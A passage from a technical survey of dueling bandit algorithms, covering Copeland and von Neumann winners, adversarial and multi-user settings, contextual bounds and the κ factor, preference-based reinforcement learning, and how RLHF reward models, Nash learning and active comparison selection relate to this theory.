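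The von Neumann winner doesn't have this problem, because copies share the weight of the original. It also agrees with the Condorcet winner when there is one. Its main drawback is that, without a Condorcet winner, it is usually a mixture of arms, so the system has to keep switching between them. On the second matrix it shows C two thirds of the time, although C's average is only 0.50. It can even leave out an arm that is both the Copeland and the Borda winner. In a five-arm matrix from Dudík and colleagues, the fourth arm wins by both of those criteria, but the von Neumann winner is an equal mixture of the first three.

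Among more than a million matrices that Dudík and colleagues sampled from the Microsoft data, no von Neumann winner mixed more than five arms, and most used one or three. In Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues' samples, the mixture included a Copeland winner 99.94% of the time, while the Copeland and Borda winners overlapped only 51% of the time. For these rankers, then, the main choice is whether to judge an arm by how many others it beats or by its average probability of winning.

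### Finding a Copeland winner

SAVAGE and other early algorithms could find a Copeland winner, but they compared every pair of arms thoroughly, with regret of order K² log T. The Copeland regret of a duel is the share of opponents that a Copeland winner beats, minus the average share that the two dueling arms beat, regardless of the margins. In the second matrix, all three arms are Copeland winners, so every duel has zero Copeland regret.

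Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues proposed two faster algorithms. The first, Copeland Confidence Bound (CCB), chooses a champion optimistically and then looks for evidence against it.

1. For each pair, compute a high and a low estimate of the win probability by adding RUCB's uncertainty bonus to the observed share of wins and subtracting it.
2. Using the high estimates, count how many opponents each arm might beat. Choose an arm with the largest count as champion.
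3. Set aside the opponents that have clearly won or lost against the champion. From the rest, choose the one with the highest estimated chance of beating it.
4. Duel the two. If no opponent is still in doubt, duel the champion against itself.

To reject an arm, CCB doesn't need to know all of its results. If a Copeland winner loses to L arms, it is enough to show that the arm loses to L + 1. CCB keeps a shortlist of that many proven opponents for each arm and often picks challengers from it. This reduces the number of pairs that need repeated testing from about K² to about K(L + 1). With C Copeland winners, the expected regret is at most of order

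(K² + (C + L) K log T)/Δ².

Here Δ is the smallest gap that matters for separating winners from the rest, and it can be much larger than the smallest gap between any two arms. The bound assumes no two arms are exactly tied. It has the form K² + K log T only if C and L stay small as K grows, as they generally did in the search data.

The K² term can matter more than the K log T term. Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues note that Bing ran 200 experiments at once. With 200 arms, K log T exceeds K² only after e²⁰⁰ duels, or about 10⁸⁷.

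The second algorithm, Scalable Copeland Bandits (SCB), removes that term. To test an arm, it picks a random opponent and repeats the duel until the better arm is clear, then scores 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The average score estimates the share of opponents that the arm beats, so an ordinary bandit algorithm can find the arm with the highest share. SCB duels that arm against itself for the rest of the block, then starts again with a much longer one.

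A few random opponents are enough to reject most arms, because only a few arms can lose to almost no others. If n arms each lose to at most d others, the n(n − 1)/2 pairs among them produce at most nd losses, so n is at most 2d + 1. For example, at most three arms can have one loss or none.

SCB's regret is at most of order K(L + log K) log T/Δ_min², which is K log K log T when L is small and the gaps are fixed. It also assumes no exact ties. Δ_min is the smallest gap between any two arms, so SCB may waste many duels on two poor arms that are nearly equal, as knockout tournaments do. In simulations, CCB had the lowest regret with five arms, but SCB did much better than CCB with 500.

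### The least regret possible

In *Copeland Dueling Bandit Problem*, Komiyama, Honda and Nakagawa (2016) worked out how much evidence any reliable algorithm needs. Suppose arm 1 is the Copeland winner with one loss, and arm 2 has three. For arm 2 to overtake arm 1, three of the learner's conclusions would have to be wrong. Arm 2 might really beat all three arms that seemed to beat it, or it might beat two of them while arm 1 has one more loss than it seemed to. An error about the duel between arms 1 and 2 counts twice because it changes both arms' losses. For every such combination, the learner must collect about ln T units of evidence across the pairs involved, using the same Kullback–Leibler measure as in the Condorcet case. The lower bound is the smallest regret with which the learner can meet all these requirements. The learner needs to confirm only one Copeland winner, even if there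 are several.

This explains why RMED, which is optimal when a Condorcet winner exists, can fail here. In the four-arm cyclic example from the previous section, RMED2 rules out arms 2, 3 and 4 by dueling them against each other, then accepts arm 1 by elimination. Those duels would look the same if arm 1 lost to all three, so a Copeland learner has to test arm 1 directly. In simulations on matrices with no Condorcet winner, RMED1 had large regret.

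Komiyama, Honda and Nakagawa proposed one algorithm that matches the lower bound and a simpler one, ECW-RMED, that is much faster to compute. Averaged over 10,000 sets of 16 rankers, the constant in front of log T was about 670 for the lower bound, 730 for ECW-RMED and 880,000 for CCB's proven bound. CCB's bound is loose, however, and in simulations on 16 rankers without a Condorcet winner, its regret was a little over three times that of ECW-RMED. The guarantees for both new algorithms assume that only one way of gathering the necessary evidence minimizes regret. ECW-RMED still did better than CCB on a matrix that breaks this assumption.

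### Sparring

The von Neumann winner comes from game theory. In the game, two players each choose an arm in secret, and the arms duel. The player whose arm loses gives the other player one point, so the game is zero-sum. The rules are the same for both, so neither has an advantage if both play well. John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that there are probabilities for choosing an arm at random that ensure a player does not lose points on average, whatever the other player does. Those probabilities are the von Neumann winner.

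Sparring, which Nir Ailon, Zohar Karnin and Thorsten Joachims proposed in 2014, finds a von Neumann winner by having two ordinary bandit learners duel each other. Each learner chooses an arm and receives the result of the duel as its reward. Both keep changing their choices, so each needs an algorithm that works even when rewards shift unpredictably. Such an algorithm gets nearly as much reward as the best fixed arm would have against the same opponent. Because one learner's gains are the other's losses, no fixed arm could have beaten both by much. Over time, the average of each learner's choices approaches a von Neumann winner.

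Dudík and colleagues extended the von Neumann winner to cases where the best arm depends on context, such as the search query. A policy is a rule that picks an arm for each context. With N policies, their version of Sparring has regret of at most order √(KT ln(N/δ)) with probability 1 − δ, measured against the best single policy. This bound grows slowly as policies are added, but the algorithm must track every policy, which is impractical when there are very many. Two other algorithms avoid this by using a standard classification method to search the policies, but their regret grows faster, at order T^(2/3). More recently, *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses a version of the von Neumann winner as the training target for language models.

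### When preferences change

The guarantee for Sparring also holds if an adversary chooses a new preference matrix before every duel. *Adversarial Dueling Bandits* (Saha, Koren and Mansour, 2020) studies the same situation with Borda scores, comparing the learner with the arm that has the highest total Borda score over all T duels. Requiring a Condorcet winner would force the adversary to favor the same arm every time.

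Borda regret must grow as K^(1/3) T^(2/3) in the worst case. The proof uses a problem in which half the arms are good and half are bad. Arms in the same half are evenly matched, and a good arm beats a bad one with probability 0.9, except for one good arm that does so with probability 0.9 + ε. Only duels against bad arms can identify this best arm, and each adds about 0.2 to the regret.

Finding the special arm takes on the order of K/ε² such duels. A learner that doesn't find it has regret of order εT. The worst ε makes the two equal:

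K/ε² = εT, so ε = (K/T)^(1/3),

and both sides are then K^(1/3) T^(2/3). For 10 arms and a million duels, this is about 21,500.

Preferences in this construction never change, so the difficulty comes from the Borda score itself. The informative opponents can be arms that the learner already knows to be bad. Zoghi and colleagues wrote in 2013 that the Borda winner needs no special methods, because an ordinary bandit algorithm can duel each arm against random opponents. This finds the winner, but the random opponents add regret. Even if the best arm leads by a fixed margin Δ, Borda regret is of order K/Δ² up to logarithmic factors, compared with K/Δ for ordinary bandits.

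Saha and colleagues also gave an algorithm, Dueling-EXP3, that matches the T^(2/3) bound up to logarithmic factors. It draws both arms from the same probability distribution and gives more weight to results from pairs it rarely chooses, which keeps its estimates of the Borda scores unbiased. It reserves some duels for arms chosen uniformly at random.

If one arm remains the Condorcet winner throughout, changing margins increase regret much less. Akash and colleagues give a bound of order √(KT), or about 3,200 in the same example. Their algorithm also has regret of order log T if preferences turn out to be fixed, and it needn't know in advance which case applies. It extends an algorithm that Aadirupa Saha and Pierre Gaillard published in 2022 to systems that show m options and record only which one the user picked. It fills the m places with copies of only two arms. With three copies of each,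 an arm that beats the other with probability 0.9 is picked with probability 0.74, because some of the contests are between identical copies. This dilution at most doubles the regret bound, but showing more options brings no benefit.

### When users disagree

Averaging preferences over users can hide that each user has a clear favorite. *Multi-User Dueling Bandits* (Ahmed and Ghasemi, 2026) keeps each user's preferences separate. All D users see each duel, such as a choice of music for a shared office, and each reports a preference. The method assumes that every user has their own Condorcet winner. A user's score for an arm is twice the probability that it beats that user's favorite, so the favorite scores 1.

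The learner looks for the mixture of arms that maximizes Nash social welfare, which is the product of the users' expected scores. Suppose two users favor X, a third favors Y, and each gives their favorite a score of 1 and the other arm 0.2. Maximizing the sum means always playing X, which leaves the third user with 0.2. The product is highest when the learner plays X three quarters of the time and Y the rest, which gives the first two users an expected score of 0.8 each and the third 0.4.

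This kind of fairness makes learning harder. To learn how a user scores an arm, the learner has to duel it against that user's favorite. If everyone else strongly dislikes that favorite, playing it brings the product close to zero. As with Borda scores, the informative duels can be the ones with high regret. Ahmed and Ghasemi proved a lower bound on regret of order T^(2/3) min(K, D)^(1/3). Their two algorithms first identify every user's favorite and then estimate the scores. Both match the lower bound's dependence on T up to logarithmic factors, but not its dependence on the numbers of arms and users.

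The experiments used randomly generated preferences with 10 users and 10 arms. Compared with learners that maximize the sum of utilities, the version that explores first and then commits gave the worst-off user about 50% more utility and lowered average utility by about 3%. Picking a user at random each time and playing that user's favorite arm was slightly better for the worst-off user, but reduced the average by a further 9%.

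## From a short list of arms to reinforcement learning and language models

With a million arms, the preference matrix covers about 500 billion pairs, and even an algorithm with regret of order K log T has to try every arm. A language model can write far more than a million answers to a single prompt. A learner can't fill in a matrix that large, so it has to predict most results using duels between other arms.

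The usual method describes each arm by d numbers called features, such as the length of an answer or how well a product matches a search. Each arm has a hidden score, which is a weighted sum of its features, and the difference between two arms' scores sets the odds that one beats the other, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The learner then needs to estimate only d weights, and a duel between any two arms helps to estimate them. In contextual dueling bandits, the features also depend on the context, such as the search query. The drawback is that the method again assumes the arms have a total order, at least within each context.

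Regret in this setting is usually strong regret, with gaps measured in scores instead of win probabilities. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) lists several algorithms since 2021 with regret of order κd√T, which no longer depends on the number of arms. The bound grows with √T instead of log T because it holds no matter how close the runner-up is to the best arm, and with millions of arms the two may be very close.

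### The cost of lopsided duels

The factor κ measures how little information a duel can give when one arm is much better than the other. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns a score difference z into a win probability. Its slope is 1/4 at z = 0, where it is steepest, and close to zero when z is large. κ is the largest value of 1/slope over all pairs of arms. If scores lie between −S and S, two arms can differ by up to 2S, and κ grows like e^(2S). At S = 5, κ exceeds 22,000.

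The worse arm wins about once in 22,000 duels when the score difference is 10, and about once in 8,000 when it is 9. A learner that has watched the pair a few hundred times will probably not have seen the worse arm win in either case, so it cannot tell the two differences apart. Differences of 0 and 1 are easy to distinguish, because the better arm's win rate rises from 50% to 73%.

For 10 features and a million duels, d√T is 10,000, but multiplying by κ gives 220 million. Regret cannot exceed 10 per duel, or 10 million in total. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound stays above the maximum possible regret until about 500 million duels.

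Two papers from September 2026 avoid this factor in the leading term. Both use the fact that a successful learner mostly duels good arms against each other. These arms have similar scores, so the slope is close to 1/4, and κ should affect only the lopsided duels, most of which come early.

Ben Yahmed and colleagues' algorithm, GINOP, chooses each pair as follows.

1. Find the score function f̂ that best fits all the duels so far, by maximum likelihood.
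2. Keep every other score function that fits nearly as well.
3. For each pair of arms x and x′, compute ω(x, x′), the most that any two of these functions disagree about the difference in score between x and x′.
4. Duel the pair with the highest f̂(x) + f̂(x′) + ω(x, x′).

Suppose the estimated scores are 2.0 for A, 1.8 for B and 0.5 for C, and that ω is 0.5 for A and B, 1.2 for A and C, and 1.3 for B and C. Adding ω to the two scores gives 4.3 for A and B, 3.7 for A and C, and 3.6 for B and C. An arm paired with itself has no uncertainty, so A against A totals 4.0. GINOP therefore duels A against B. Once ω for that pair drops below 0.2, A against A has the higher total. By then every function still in the set scores A above B, so the learner can safely stop comparing them.

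This rule limits the regret of each duel to ω(x, x′), provided that the true score function is in the set. Let x* be the best arm. Since GINOP preferred the pair (x, x′) to the pair (x, x*),

f̂(x*) + ω(x, x*) ≤ f̂(x′) + ω(x, x′).

The true lead of x* over x is at most f̂(x*) − f̂(x) + ω(x, x*), and therefore at most f̂(x′) − f̂(x) + ω(x, x′). By the same argument, the lead of x* over x′ is at most f̂(x) − f̂(x′) + ω(x, x′). The estimates cancel when we average the two bounds, leaving ω(x, x′). So a duel can add a lot of regret only if the learner is unsure how the two arms compare.

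For scores that are linear in the features, GINOP's regret is of order d√T + κd³, up to logarithmic factors. The first term matches a known lower bound. The second does not grow with T, but it is large, at 22 million for 10 features and S = 5. By the same rough estimate as before, the guarantee becomes meaningful after about 2 million duels instead of 500 million.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, choose the two arms differently. The first is the arm with the highest estimated score. The second is an arm that also has a high estimated score, or that does much better against the first under some plausible score function than under the current estimate. Their leading term is also free of κ, but their fixed term for linear scores contains κ², so it exceeds a trillion in the same example.

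Both results extend to nonlinear score functions, with other measures of complexity replacing d. Neither paper gives an efficient way to run its algorithm exactly on such functions. In simulations with 30 arms and 2,000 duels, GINOP had lower regret than the earlier methods that depend on κ. It did about as well as one earlier method that had already removed κ for a particular class of smooth functions.

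### Trajectories and policies as arms

In reinforcement learning, a learner takes a series of actions, each of which affects the situation, or state, it faces next. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a trajectory is the record of states and actions from one run. Normally the learner receives numerical rewards along the way. In preference-based reinforcement learning, it instead runs two policies, and a person says which trajectory was better. An ordinary dueling bandit is the special case in which each run lasts one step.

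There are far too many policies to treat each one as a separate arm. With 6 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, there are 2^60, or about 10^18. But if a trajectory's score is the sum of a hidden reward for each action taken in each state, the learner has only 12 rewards to estimate. It also has to learn how actions lead from one state to another. And since each duel yields only a win or a loss for the whole trajectory, it has to work out which actions contributed to the result.

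Dueling Posterior Sampling, which Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019) proposed, extends Thompson's method of choosing by random draws. Each round has three steps.

1. Draw a plausible set of rewards and a plausible model of how states change, given the results so far, and compute the best policy for that imagined world. Do this twice, independently, to get two policies.
2. Run both policies and ask which trajectory was better.
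3. Update the model of the states from the moves observed. Update the rewards by regression on the difference between the trajectories, so that if the winner took some action four times in a given state and the loser took it once, the estimated reward for that action tends to rise.

When the evidence is thin, the draws differ widely and the learner explores. As it accumulates, both draws tend to produce the same policy.

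Novoseller and colleagues proved that with high probability the regret eventually grows no faster than N√(2AT log A), where N is the number of states, A the number of actions and T the total number of steps. They believed this was the first regret guarantee for preference-based reinforcement learning. The proof doesn't show how soon the regret settles to that rate, and it assumes win probabilities are a linear function of the score difference, not a logistic one. In three simulated tasks, their algorithm was competitive with one that received the true numerical rewards.

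Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, gave a guarantee for any number of runs under the logistic model. Their algorithm keeps every policy that might still be the best and duels the two whose difference is most uncertain. A trajectory's score can depend on features of the whole run, such as how smooth a robot's movement looks, and need not be a sum over steps. When the learner doesn't know how states change, the regret again includes the factor κ and is of order κd√T plus terms that grow with the numbers of states and actions.

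### How far RLHF fits

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's choices between its answers. In dueling bandit terms, the prompt is the context, the two answers are the arms, and the annotator's choice is the result of the duel. The standard method fits a Bradley–Terry score function, called a reward model, to these choices, then trains the language model to write answers with high scores. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) explicitly treats the collection of comparisons as a contextual dueling bandit.

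The fit is imperfect, partly because developers often collect all the comparisons in advance, so the learner cannot choose its duels. Some approaches combine existing comparisons with online learning. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025), for example, starts from old comparisons by annotators of varying reliability and then continues with random draws like those in Dueling Posterior Sampling.

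The goal is also different. RLHF maximizes the reward model's score minus a penalty, which is λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained model and the one it started from. The penalty keeps the model from drifting toward strange answers that the reward model overrates. Under the best policy, each answer's probability is proportional to its original probability times e^(score/λ). If two answers start out equally likely, one scores 1 point higher and λ is 0.5, the best policy still gives the lower-scoring answer about 12% of the time.

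A paid annotator charges the same to compare two bad answers as two good ones, so the goal is to get the best final model for the money spent on labels. This is closer to identifying the best arm with few duels than to minimizing regret.

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, proved that learning from preferences is in one respect no harder than learning from rewards, even though a preference carries less information. They place an interface between an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and the human. Whenever the algorithm needs the reward of a trajectory, the interface checks all the reward functions consistent with the comparisons so far. If they all give nearly the same difference in reward between this trajectory and a fixed reference trajectory, the interface returns that difference without consulting the human. Otherwise, the human compares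 the two trajectories repeatedly, and the interface converts the share of wins into a difference in reward and discards the functions that no longer fit.

Any algorithm that tolerates small errors in its rewards then needs exactly as many runs as it would with real rewards. The number of human comparisons depends on the complexity of the reward function, not on the number of runs. It also grows with the square of 1/slope at the flattest point of the link function, which converts score differences into win probabilities, so learning from lopsided comparisons still takes many of them.

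The proof requires the link function to be known and nowhere flat. Wang and colleagues show that the best policy can be impossible to determine when the annotator always picks the better trajectory. Suppose one action always leads to outcome A, and another leads to B or C with equal probability. The annotator always prefers B to A and A to C. The first action is better if A's reward is above the average of B's and C's, but the annotator's choices show only the order of the three rewards. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the annotator sometimes picks the worse outcome, and how often this happens shows how far apart the rewards are.

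### Reward models and equilibria

All of this assumes that one score per answer can represent people's preferences. Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved in 2023 that when annotators disagree, a reward model scores answers like a Borda count.

The reason lies in the maximum likelihood fit. If annotators compare every pair of answers equally often and the model is free to give each answer its own score s_i, the best fit satisfies

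Σ_j σ(s_i − s_j) = Σ_j p_ij

for every answer i. In other words, the model predicts the right total number of wins for each answer, even if it gets individual pairs wrong. The left side increases with s_i, and the right side is the Borda average times the number of answers. The scores therefore rank the answers in Borda order.

Suppose 51% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the other 49% rank them B, C, A. This produces the first matrix from the previous section, where A is the Condorcet winner and B the Borda winner. The fitted model gives B the highest score and predicts that B beats A 67% of the time, although only 49% of annotators prefer B to A.

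An alternative is to look for the von Neumann winner, a policy that no other policy beats on average. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits Wang and colleagues with first considering this version of the problem, which they reduced to two-player reinforcement learning. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) adapted it to language models. It replaces the reward model with a preference model, which estimates the probability that a person prefers one answer to another. It then sets up a game in which each player chooses a policy and incurs a penalty, with weight τ, for departing from the starting model. The game has a single equilibrium, which the paper's algorithm, Nash-MD, approaches by repeatedly blending the current policy with the starting model and training against the blend. If the preference model is known, the distance to the equilibrium after T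 steps is of order 1/T.

In the example, the equilibrium without a penalty is always A, the Condorcet winner. That isn't obviously better than the reward model's choice, because 49% of annotators rank A last and none rank B last.

The penalty also brings the two methods closer. At equilibrium, each answer's probability is its original probability times e^(P/τ), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1, where P is the answer's chance of beating the equilibrium policy. If all three answers start equally likely and τ is 0.01, the equilibrium policy gives A 73% of the time and B 27%. If τ is 0.1, it gives A 47%, B 50% and C 3%. The stronger penalty keeps C in use, so B again benefits from always beating it.

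*Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies this equilibrium approach to image generators. In *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) study how quickly a learner can find the equilibrium from duels alone. Their preference model describes each answer by d features but allows cyclic preferences. They show that the penalty makes learning easier, because it gives the objective enough curvature that an error of ε in the estimated preferences adds regret of order ε² instead of ε. Regret measured on the penalized game then grows only with (log T)², as long as the answers cover all the features well. Their proof extends such fast rates, previously proved only for the Kullback–Leibler penalty, to a wide class of penalties.

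The bound also contains a factor of d⁴, so the benefit may appear only after many duels. With 10 features and a moderate penalty, the alternative bound of order d²√T is smaller until about 2 billion duels, ignoring constants and the effect of coverage.

### Choosing which comparisons to label

Melikidze and colleagues tested whether dueling bandit algorithms choose useful comparisons for RLHF. For each prompt, 30 open-weight language models wrote an answer. A reward model estimated each answer's score and the uncertainty of that estimate, and a selection rule picked two answers to compare. A large language model acted as the annotator to keep the experiment affordable. It rated both answers from 1 to 5 on four qualities, and the answer with the higher average won. The reward model then learned from the results before the next batch.

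The researchers used each finished dataset of about 60,000 comparisons to train the same 8-billion-parameter model in two ways. They fine-tuned it to give better answers, using a method called direct preference optimization (DPO) that needs no separate reward model, and they trained it as a reward model. The gains over the base model, on benchmarks scored from 0 to 1, were:

| How each pair was chosen | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
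|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Double Thompson Sampling | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB, another dueling bandit rule | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| InfoMax, the most uncertain pair | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| DRTS, one likely good and one likely bad answer | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB, the largest plausible difference | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| DeltaQwen, always the same large and small model | +0.137 | +0.100 |

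The three existing dueling bandit rules did worse than random choice for fine-tuning. Double Thompson Sampling and MaxMinLCB found good answers, as designed, but compared them with each other, which left the model little contrast to learn from. DRTS reverses one of the two draws in Double Thompson Sampling to look for a bad answer to pair with the good one. With DRTS or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons gave a better fine-tuned model than 60,000 random ones. Reward models needed about 40,000 comparisons to match training on a full dataset chosen without active selection.

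DeltaQwen, which needs no labels because it assumes that the larger model's answer is better, did best for fine-tuning. It did much worse than random choice for reward models, and its advantage disappeared with two other fine-tuning methods. Random choice and Double Thompson Sampling also did much better with those methods, though only on large datasets. The case against dueling bandit rules is therefore strongest for DPO. The experiment doesn't show how the rules would perform with human annotators, who may disagree with one another more than a single judge model does with itself.

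*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) recommends nearly the opposite for training reward models, which is to compare answers with almost equal scores because those results are the least predictable. This agrees with the theory behind κ, in which close duels reveal the most about the scores. Yet in Melikidze and colleagues' experiment, the rule that favored large differences produced the best reward model. This may be because the theory assumes the Bradley–Terry model is correct, whereas a real judge's choice between two similar answers may depend on things that no score captures.

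Using fewer labels does not necessarily reduce computation, since 30 models have to answer every prompt before the rule can choose two answers. In *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues present DOTA, a method that chooses the prompts first and generates answers only for those. It uses a single pass through the model being trained to estimate how much a comparison would change that model. They argue that the model learns little from comparing two answers if it already favors the better one, even when their scores differ greatly. In tests with three models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on 13 tasks, DOTA cut total computation to about a third without making the trained models worse.
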